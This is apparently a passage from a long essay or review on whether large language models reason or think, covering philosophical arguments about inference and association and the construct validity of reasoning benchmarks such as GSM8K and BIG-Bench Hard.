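In both thought experiments the reader knows from the start how the machine works. Nobody fully knows how an LLM works, so sceptics have to argue from its behaviour and training. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines both kinds of argument. Its four authors, two of whom work at Google, think it reasonable to attribute a mind to something that converses coherently and knowledgeably unless there is a good reason not to, and they ask whether either argument provides one.

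Under the first, which they call the robustness strategy, a model's success on a problem is weaker evidence of ability if small changes to the problem make the model fail.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that a failure may have another cause. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, a problem more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. There is also no agreed standard for how different a new problem must be from the training data, or for how far a machine's mistakes may differ from a person's before they show that an ability is missing.

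These points are strong reasons not to draw conclusions from a single odd failure. They are weaker when a model fails on many kinds of altered problem and no quirk of its input explains the pattern. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks a capacity.

They call the second kind of argument the etiological strategy, because it appeals to causes. According to one version, there is no need to say that a model reasons, because its training or mechanism shows that it "just predicts the next word". This works only if the two explanations compete and the one without reasoning is better, but often both can be true. Neurons explain human behaviour too, and few people conclude from this that nobody has beliefs. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a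 logic problem, and a model might learn to solve it by learning logic.

The explanation that a model predicts the next word is also uninformative, because it fits whatever the model writes. It applies both to a model that reasons and to one that matches superficial patterns, so it cannot distinguish between them. A similar explanation succeeds for Block's machine, because once we know that it looks up stored replies, we can explain those replies without supposing that it reasons, and we can predict that it will fail at the first remark outside its table. Grzankowski and colleagues do think that this kind of explanation gives some reason to doubt a model's reports of conscious experience, since training on human descriptions of such experience plausibly explains the reports without any experience in the model.

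Another version of the strategy holds that LLMs have the wrong kind of history to understand anything. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot express an intention to communicate, partly because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people think and want from their writing, or from later training on their preferences. They add that cognitive science has not settled which histories or kinds of body a mind requires. Bender and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs more support, although these replies do not show that any model has learned to represent what people think and want.

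Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. On this view, people can credit LLMs with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, for example as internal states that represent something and have the right effects on behaviour, while remaining cautious about consciousness. Part of their case is that people readily describe LLMs in these terms, but this is weak support because, as they acknowledge, people did the same with ELIZA. Even on the undemanding account, someone would have to show that a particular model has the right kind of internal states, and fluent conversation alone does not show that.

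## What it means to reason or think

People who disagree about whether LLMs reason often mean different things by "reason". Even "inference" has two senses, which Boghossian distinguishes in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019). It can mean an argument, which is a set of statements made up of premises and a conclusion, or it can mean what a person does in getting from one belief to another.

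### Definitions of reasoning

On the least demanding definition, a system reasons if it produces conclusions that follow from what it was given. *Language and Thought* (2025) uses a similarly weak definition. It argues that once we accept that LLMs do more than repeat their training data, we need little further argument to show that they make inferences, because they draw sensible conclusions about so many subjects.

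The philosopher Boghossian focuses on how a person reaches a conclusion. In his fullest example, someone asks herself what follows from a proposition she believes. It strikes her that a second proposition does. She checks that the second is no less plausible than the denial of the first, and then accepts it. In an earlier paper, he made part of this process a condition on all inference. Under this condition, which he called the Taking Condition, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, rejects the condition, partly because he thinks it cannot explain everything that people know by inference.

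Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a less demanding account of inference in *Inferential Transitions*. They count a step from one thought to another as an inference if a logical rule built into the mind produces it, whatever the thoughts are about. The step can be fast and unconscious. They cite an experiment in which people read a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Seeing p made q come to mind more easily, but seeing q did not do the same for p, although it should have if the two were merely associated.

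Some philosophers contrast inference with association, a link that forms because two thoughts have occurred together. Someone who eats a banana every morning might move from "I will eat a banana tomorrow" to "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" by inference or by association. Suppose she then learns that bananas are really red and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank. If she was inferring, she will stop making that move, but if she was associating, she will keep thinking of yellow until she has seen enough bananas that aren't yellow. Most of these philosophers use "thinking" to cover both inference and association.

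In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as more than a single logical step. The system must search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects a question to its answer, and what it has found so far must determine its next step and when it stops. The paper distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces a stored text almost exactly, and from what it calls comprehension, which relies on learned associations and still works when the wording changes.

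### One question, three routes

Three systems are asked, "All metals conduct electricity. Gallium is a metal. Does gallium conduct electricity?" The first answers yes because it has stored this question with its answer. The second answers yes because "gallium", "metal" and "conducts" often occur together in its training text. The third applies the rule that if all A are B, and x is A, then x is B. All three give the same answer here, and their answers differ only when the question changes.

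| Question | Memory | Association | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All metals are insulators. Gallium is a metal. Does it follow that gallium conducts electricity? | Nothing stored | Probably yes | No |
| All metals conduct electricity. Indium conducts electricity. Does it follow that indium is a metal? | Nothing stored | Probably yes | No |

Indium is in fact a metal, but this does not follow from the premises, since other things might conduct electricity too.

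If reasoning means producing conclusions that follow from the premises, all three systems reasoned about the original question. By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, only the third did. By Boghossian's condition, even the third may not have, because a rule can operate in a system that doesn't take the premises to support the conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues would probably not count any of them, since the problem takes one fixed step and requires no search. The claim that a model "reasoned its way" to an answer could therefore be true by one of these definitions and false by the other three, even if everyone agrees about what the model did.

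### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT fails to meet a condition on thinking of any kind. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument for LLMs in general:

1. If LLMs think, they are rational.
2. If LLMs think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore LLMs do not think.

The conclusion follows because nothing can be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. They call an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

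Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that an LLM's evidence would consist of facts about words, for instance that "Paris" usually comes after "the capital of France is". An LLM that concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France would be confusing a word with the thing it names. This seems too strict, because people mostly write the truth about capitals, so a pattern in what they write is some evidence about France. A child who learns the fact from an atlas also starts from printed words. Stoljar and Zhang concede that an LLM's conclusions might be about words too, in which case its inferences could be correct. They say this doesn't much help anyone who believes that ChatGPT thinks, but it would make the second premise false, and the LLM would still be thinking, though about text.

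To support the first premise, they ask the reader to imagine a thinker whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to conclude that this was never a thinker than that it was an extremely irrational one. The example supports only the weaker claim that a thinker gets some inferences right. Someone who makes correct inferences a tenth of the time is not rational by their definition, but the example gives no reason to deny that she thinks. They could use the weaker claim in their argument, but they would then have to show that an LLM never makes a correct inference.

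Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that whatever is irrational thinks, because it makes incorrect inferences, an incorrect inference is still an inference, and making inferences is thinking. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework does not conclude that the pupil made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that very different theories of inference agree on this. On the philosopher Cameron Buckner's theory, for example, a lioness makes an inference when she judges that a giraffe in sand is stuck, as others were before, and can safely be attacked. She has still made an inference if the sand is slightly too shallow and the giraffe kicks her in the head.

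This shows that thinkers can infer badly, but it does not quite refute Stoljar and Zhang. They could agree that anything irrational thinks. They could add that something that got every inference wrong would not be inferring at all, so it would be neither irrational nor a thinker. The teacher is sure that the pupil made an inference partly because the pupil gets other problems right.

Gottlieb and colleagues also raise a stronger objection, that a mind could move from thought to thought only by association. It would make no inferences, so it would not be rational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, but it would still think. When the word "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind, for example, people say that it made them think of lawyers. Anyone who reserves "thinking" for inference can dispute this, though Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that the disagreement would then be close to verbal.

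### Minds that only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues believe that if LLMs think, they probably think only by association. They distinguish association from inference by what can change the link between two thoughts. Giving someone reasons can change an inference, but an association responds only to extinction, which presents one thing repeatedly without the other, or to counterconditioning, which gives that thing the opposite emotional value. For example, someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel queasy at its smell even after learning that the fish had been poisoned.

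They then consider the ways of changing an LLM. Further training on text resembles extinction. A model that had read only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop putting "furiously" after "sleep" once it had read enough of Wikipedia. Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Developers can also raise a model's temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random, but this is like putting electrodes in a brain and reveals nothing about any particular link.

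Chats are the hard case for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a user shows a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, the model will pair 4 with 9, as if it had worked out that y = 2x + 1. They grant that this does not look much like associative learning, but discount it because the network's weights, the numbers inside it, stay fixed during a chat. They argue that a reason can guide a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that any beliefs an LLM has are in its weights, so nothing a user types can become one of its beliefs.

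That requirement is too strong, because people can reason without acquiring beliefs. Boghossian notes that they also infer from suppositions. Someone told to suppose that bananas are red can work out that a banana would match a tomato, while still believing that bananas are yellow. The temporary activity in a network during a chat might play the same role as a supposition. If so, a model that changes its answer when a user gives it a good reason has passed the test for inference, at least on that occasion.

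### Markov kernels

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to the word "reasoning" on different grounds. He finds that most definitions describe it as thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that an LLM does not do this. An LLM takes a context *x*, the text so far, and gives every possible next token *y* a probability, written κ(*y* | *x*). Mathematicians call such a function a Markov kernel. It is "memoryless", meaning that the probabilities depend only on the present context and not on how that text was produced.

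Højer proposes two measures of how closely a kernel imitates logic. The first is how much the probabilities change when someone rewords a question without changing its logic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the gallium question and 0.85 when the two premises are swapped, with the remaining probability going to "no" each time. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.10, whereas a perfectly logical system would score 0. The second is how far the probability of the correct conclusion falls short of 1, which here is 0.15 in the worse case.

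Training does not guarantee that either number reaches zero. It rewards a model for matching its training data, so Højer regards any logic in the output as a statistical regularity that the model has picked up. He would replace "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. That choice is unfortunate because philosophers use "inference" for what he says is missing.

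The kernel description alone cannot rule out reasoning, because it also fits systems that plainly follow logical rules. A ten-line program that applies the rule about A and B and prints "yes" or "no" is a Markov kernel whose probabilities are all 1 or 0. In principle, someone could also describe a person this way, by giving the probability of each possible next word for every state of her brain and surroundings, but that would not show that she never reasons. The term "memoryless" also means little here, since an LLM's context includes every step it has written so far. There are far too many possible contexts to store, as with the conversations in Block's table, so a model must calculate its probabilities, and the kernel description leaves out how.

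Højer's point about training is better. Nothing guarantees that a model will be consistent, and he cites several studies in which models were not. But developers now also reward reasoning models when a program confirms that their steps or answers are correct, as Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, so these models are trained to do more than match text. This does not guarantee that they will reason logically, but nothing in a human upbringing guarantees that either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind may have a rule built in and still break it most of the time, because of lapses in attention or memory. A model that has a rule but often lapses could get the same scores on Højer's measures as one that has no rule but imitates it well. Højer accepts that his measures would show only how stable the output is.

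### Explanations without explaining

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained. Inference to the best explanation also requires comparing rain with another possible cause, such as a sprinkler, and accepting whichever explains the evidence better. Floridi and colleagues argue that LLMs have a "stochastic core" (they pick words by probability) and only appear to use abduction because they were trained on explanations that people wrote.

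Floridi and colleagues invented an example to illustrate this, in which a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then says the battery is more likely based on the user's description, although the user has given none. They say the model has merely learned that people finish such answers by choosing the most likely cause. Because the exchange is invented, it is not evidence of what any model does. A real test would be to add facts, for example that the battery is new and the headlights are bright, and check whether the model then names the oil as the more likely cause.

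Their contrast between probability and abduction is also less sharp than it sounds. They report that some philosophers consider inference to the best explanation an informal version of Bayes' rule, and that medical programs effectively perform it by calculating the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. A system can therefore be entirely statistical and still infer causes. The real disagreement is whether an LLM's probabilities concern only the next word, or whether the network also represents batteries and oil and uses those representations to choose that word.

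Floridi and colleagues also argue that LLMs propose explanations but do not check them unless connected to other tools. They suggest that a model that outperforms people has seen many similar problems and will fail if the format changes. That is plausible for standard exam questions, but much less so for a problem that nobody had solved before.

Kempt and Lavie, by contrast, count imitated reasoning as a kind of reasoning, though a brittle one that lacks common sense. They call it simulated reasoning. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud. It tries one approach, identifies a mistake in its own text and tries another, and this sometimes solves the problem. Searle's point that a simulated rainstorm wets nothing does not obviously apply here, because a simulated addition produces the actual sum. Simulation is therefore enough under the definition that requires only that conclusions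 follow from their premises. Under the stricter definitions, it depends on whether the written steps help produce the answer.

### Faithfulness and validity

Nwadike and colleagues propose that researchers stop treating the percentage of correct answers as a measure of reasoning and instead judge whether a model's chain of thought is valid and faithful. It is valid if each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model actually relied on.

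The letter-writing problem from GSM8K shows how valid reasoning differs from faithful reasoning. A model writes that James fills 12 pages a week, multiplies by 52 and answers 624. Anyone can check that these steps are valid. To test whether they are faithful, a researcher changes 12 to 10 in the model's text and lets the model continue. If it now answers 520, it was using that step. If it still answers 624, it may have memorized the answer and not used the step. A chain of thought can also be faithful but invalid, as when someone uses a wrong method and accurately reports each step.

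The second result also has an innocent explanation. The model might answer 624 because it noticed the changed number and corrected it, as a careful person would correct a wrong number in her notes. Researchers would have to read what the model wrote next to tell whether it did this or made no use of the text.

Experiments have found models whose answers barely change when their written steps are changed, and Nwadike and colleagues do not dispute this. They want developers to measure and improve faithfulness, and they cite training methods that have made answers depend more on the steps. Critics can also object that a model might reason internally and write something else. Nwadike and colleagues agree that reasoning can be hidden, and point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who kept reasoning after he lost his speech. A model may therefore have reasoned even if its chain of thought is not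 a record of that reasoning.

An LLM produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry out a long search before it writes something down. For a short problem like the one about James, the network might do the whole calculation internally, and the written steps might not contribute to the answer. For a problem that needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to store partial results in the tokens it writes, although it need not use those tokens in the way their ordinary meaning suggests.

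## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Software marks GSM8K answers by comparing the final number with a stored one, ignoring the steps, but researchers present the score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call reasoning a construct, an attribute that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what that evidence should be, and their different standards can lead to different conclusions about whether GSM8K measures reasoning.

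### Three accounts of validity

An employer who picks workers with a block puzzle can later check whether the high scorers did the job well. No one can check a test of anxiety this way, because no other measure of anxiety is beyond doubt either. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking such a test against a theory. They called the laws that connect a construct such as anxiety to other constructs and to observable behaviour a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores match the network's predictions.

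They illustrated this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose its scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. All of these results fit the theory that the test measures anxiety, whereas scores on a test of ambition should have correlated with career aims.

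For GSM8K, a simple theory of multi-step reasoning might predict that models with high scores also do well on long logic puzzles, that models do worse on problems with more steps, and that scores have little to do with how many historical dates a model knows. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended studying the mistakes people make. If most errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score reflects poor reading more than poor mathematics.

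In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a single concept that should cover both the meaning of a test's scores and the social consequences of using the test. He thought each interpretation and each use of the scores needs evidence, since a test is not valid in itself. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, developed this into a method in which the tester writes out the whole argument from the answers to the conclusion and then checks every step.

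A benchmark score can be valid for one purpose but not another. Someone might argue that a model whose GSM8K answers match the stored ones has solved those problems, that it would therefore solve most problems of this type, that it could therefore do the sums in a household budget, and that a school may therefore use it as a tutor. The GSM1k experiment supports the step from the GSM8K problems to others like them, at least for the leading models of 2024. It does not support the step to tutoring, because a tutor also has to work out why a child went wrong.

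Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. For GSM8K, this means asking whether models have something that deserves the name "multi-step reasoning", and whether some models score higher because they have more of it. One way to investigate this is to change a step in a model's chain of thought and see whether its answer changes.

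These accounts disagree when scores correlate as predicted but for the wrong reason. Suppose some models do better than others on both GSM8K and logic puzzles only because they have memorised more of each. Someone who checked only that correlation would count it as evidence that GSM8K is valid. Borsboom and colleagues would say that GSM8K measures memory in these models, however high the correlation.

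The word "measures" has several meanings. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, examines the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" under different theories of measurement. On the strictest theory, the sentence is false because two people can get the same IQ score by answering different questions correctly. GSM8K fails this standard too, since two models can each score 80% by solving different sets of problems. On a looser theory, a test measures whatever its average score reflects, so every test is valid for something, and GSM8K measures the ability to solve GSM8K problems. A third theory requires scores to rise with one underlying variable and depend systematically on nothing else, so GSM8K would fail if its scores also depended on reading skill. Borsboom and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that whether IQ tests "really" measure intelligence becomes a purely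 factual question only after someone chooses a theory of measurement.

### Four kinds of evidence

Whichever account they prefer, researchers mostly look for the same few kinds of evidence.

A test has content validity if its items cover what the construct involves. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that finds relevant items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. In searches for tasks that ask for a function in a particular programming language, 87% of the returned items were relevant for Python, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. An LLM judged the relevance, so the percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large suggests that a high score for "coding" may mostly reflect skill in Python.

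Convergent validity requires tests of the same construct to agree. Diddee and colleagues compared how eight models ranked on different tests of the same subject. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came nearly last on passage-completion items about Hinduism. The difference in format may explain this. If so, at least one of the tests measures something besides knowledge of Hinduism.

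A test has discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Kearns argues that if scores on a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with scores on geography trivia as with other mathematics scores, there would be no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. He examined 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks, and found that their average correlation was 0.64. Two tests that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects had a correlation of 0.93, while Sports Understanding and Web of Lies, which have little in common, had a correlation of 0.11. The tests seem to distinguish some abilities, but a model that does well on one test usually does well on most of the others.

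A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something that matters outside the test. A company that wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms should check whether models with higher scores fill them in more accurately. According to Cronbach and Meehl, if coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test is still a good measure of intellectual ability if her schoolwork also improves, but a poor one if only the score rises. Training a model on thousands of school word problems is a kind of coaching, and it would not undermine GSM8K as evidence of mathematical ability if the model also got better at tax forms.

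### Bean and colleagues' review

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers consider whether their benchmarks measure what they claim to. The study began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and an LLM then screened out the plainly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

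The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper. The questions covered the phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure (for GSM8K, multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task, the scoring rule, and the paper's claims about the results.

Some of the answers were:

- 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon. Of these definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. By these figures, about 59% of all the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none.
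- 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. (Elsewhere the review gives 38.2% as the share that reused either benchmarks or exams.)
- 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, which are items chosen because they were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
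- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Convenience samples are a problem because questions written for one purpose may not suit another. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

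On a test of 250 questions, a model that would get 80% right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 75% to 85% by chance. A three-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, yet 84% of the papers gave no statistics to help readers judge whether a lead was due to chance.

When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are rough. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences. A missing explanation does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because its makers may have chosen good items without saying why.

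Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions. They were less satisfied with treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. GSM8K's makers attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommended finding out how much of each skill every problem requires. They also suggested rewording the questions, and other researchers have since done this in several ways.

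### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that benchmark makers, who usually start by writing the test, should first write down the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl described. He thinks Borsboom's account demands too much, since it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers have found mechanisms inside LLMs for narrow tasks such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben thinks Messick and Kane's account offers too little, because it examines the conclusions people draw from a score without settling what "reasoning" means.

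His procedure has four steps. Researchers first specify which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other abilities. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and check that it covers the task, agrees with other benchmarks of the same task and predicts practical results. Next, they combine the task scores into a reasoning score and test whether it correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. For example, it should rise with working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Finally, if the results conflict with the theory, they revise the benchmarks or the theory.

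Under this scheme, GSM8K would be at most one of several task benchmarks, and a model could not get a high reasoning score from school word problems alone. This is clearly better than letting a benchmark's creator choose its name.

The last step is the hardest. Freiesleben reports that some studies have found LLMs with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory scores, which the theory based on humans does not predict. Either set of tests may be bad, or the two abilities may not go together in machines. He admits that there is no straightforward way to tell and thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmarks first. This is sensible while benchmarks are poor, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmarks would never discover that the theory was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl held that someone who keeps getting negative results must eventually give up the claim that the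 test measures the construct.

Kearns thinks it is a mistake to start from a theory of human abilities, because people and LLMs are such different systems. He describes how Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort the tests on a public leaderboard by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben could reply that nobody had designed those tests with the theory in mind. He also has a good reason to start with people, because readers who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would if it described a person. If the network for machines turns out to be very different, another word would be clearer.

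Borsboom objects to networks because correlations, however large, are not enough. Freiesleben answers that if an ability causes the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so checking for them is at least a necessary test. Even if no ability causes the scores, he thinks a good match with the theory partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology. He may be right, but the match would justify predicting how a model will score on related tests, and most people mean more than that when they say a model reasons.

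### Separating ability from size

Testing a network requires estimating abilities that nobody can observe. Psychologists usually do this with a latent factor model, which treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error. In symbols, x = Lf + e, where x is the list of scores, f the abilities, L the weights and e the errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an arithmetic test has a weight of 0.8 on mathematical ability and 0.1 on reading. An AI model with a mathematical ability of 2 and a reading ability of 1 should score 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, in units where 0 is average. If it scores 1.6, the error is −0.1. Software finds the weights and abilities that best reproduce the correlations between the tests.

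With LLMs, this method can produce a factor that reflects size rather than ability. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) tend to do better on nearly everything, so the software may find one big factor behind all the scores. Ilić and Gignac found such a factor and named it "artificial general ability". It accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores among 591 models, and model size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the factor. Kearns suspected that such factors were mostly proxies for size.

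Computer scientists have a different method, based on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Ruan and colleagues (2024) adapted these laws to predict performance from a few abilities, which they extracted from benchmark scores by principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Because it has no error term, it counts score differences caused by one test's odd answer format as differences in ability.

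Kearns's model combines the two methods in three steps:

1. It adjusts each score for guessing and for the fact that the last few points are the hardest to gain.
2. It predicts each ability from the logarithm of the number of parameters, while allowing a model to be better or worse than its size suggests.
3. It predicts each adjusted score from the abilities, plus an error specific to that test.

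The first step converts each score to the logarithm of (score − chance) / (1 − score), apart from a rescaling for each test. On a test with two options per question, chance is 0.5. Going from 70% to 75% raises the adjusted score from −0.41 to 0, while going from 90% to 95% raises it twice as much, from 1.39 to 2.20.

Kearns applied this to the scores of 4,395 models on the 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard. The models came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. He compared versions with and without the adjustment, and with and without model size. The table gives the largest factors in three of these versions.

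| Version | Share of the tests' common variation that each factor explains | Variation in each factor that size accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Adjusted scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Adjusted scores, with size (Kearns's model) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

Kearns's model replaces the dominant factor with three others. One is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, another on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks that involve keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

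His own results make this doubtful. The dominant factor also disappears when he adjusts the scores but leaves out size, so the adjustment must have removed it. The new factors follow size about as closely as the old ones did. When he controlled for size in a separate analysis, the average correlation between the tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something other than size also makes models good at many tests. It might be better training data, a general ability or mere familiarity with multiple-choice questions, but these results don't show which.

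Including size improved the statistical model's scores on two standard measures that weigh fit to the data against complexity. The version without size scored slightly better on measures of fit alone.

To test his model's predictions, Kearns left out one test at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He then used those abilities to fit the lower four-fifths of scores on the missing test and predict the top fifth. His model's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. It beat Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64, where the usual threshold is 0.05). About 70% of the gap between the two methods' average errors comes from a single test, Temporal Sequences.

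Kearns's work is more convincing as a warning than as a finished measure of abilities. If GSM8K scores rose and fell with scores on other reasoning tests, that would be weak evidence that they all measured reasoning, because large models do well on most tests. Comparing models of similar size would be better. Kearns acknowledges that he did not start from a theory of which abilities to expect, and that his results do not show that the abilities cause the scores.

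### The standard for human tests

Requiring a nomological network before saying that GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning may seem like a double standard, because people accept human tests on much less evidence. A school can use an arithmetic test without such a network. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the first Binet intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. Borsboom (2006) complains that serious statistical modelling of measurement is rare throughout psychology.

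The school, however, relies on evidence that others have already collected. Psychologists have spent decades studying how reasoning, memory and other abilities correlate in people, and a new test for children can draw on that work. Psychologists also came to trust the Binet scale more over time. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would believe the score and look for another explanation for the teachers' opinion, such as poor study habits.

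Little of this evidence is about machines, and contamination is only one reason it may not apply to them. Human abilities change slowly, but the population of LLMs changes every few months, so a correlation found among the models of 2024 may not hold in 2026. That population also consists of whatever developers choose to release. Many of the models are near-copies of one another, which is partly why Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. These differences matter even more to researchers who define AGI by a machine's scores on batteries of human tests.

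Human tests may still be useful for machines, but researchers have to collect the evidence again. In some ways this is easier than it was with people. Freiesleben points out that it is hard to get the same people to take tests of many different abilities, but easy to run another benchmark on the same LLM.

A score can also be meaningful when the evidence for its validity is imperfect, since Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree. They imagined a creativity test whose scores have a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant to creativity as they define it, and 0.60 with success at solving practical problems in a laboratory, which is relevant. Squaring these figures suggests that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is unrelated to creativity and, more tentatively, that at least 36% reflects it. Creativity would then account for between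 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Researchers could try to find similar limits for GSM8K by comparing its scores with separate tests of reading and multi-step logic, among models of about the same size.

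## Changed and unseen problems

Correlations between tests seldom show why a model got a particular question right. Experimenters can investigate this more directly by changing the question or asking one that nobody has answered. If the model still succeeds, it probably did not rely on a stored answer. It may fail because it lacks the ability, but something else may also have caused the failure.

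### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines that match human accuracy but make mistakes no person would. Some of these mistakes reveal a difference in underlying capacity, and others are superficial.

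*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, so we can apply the terms to a machine without first deciding whether it knows anything. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic.

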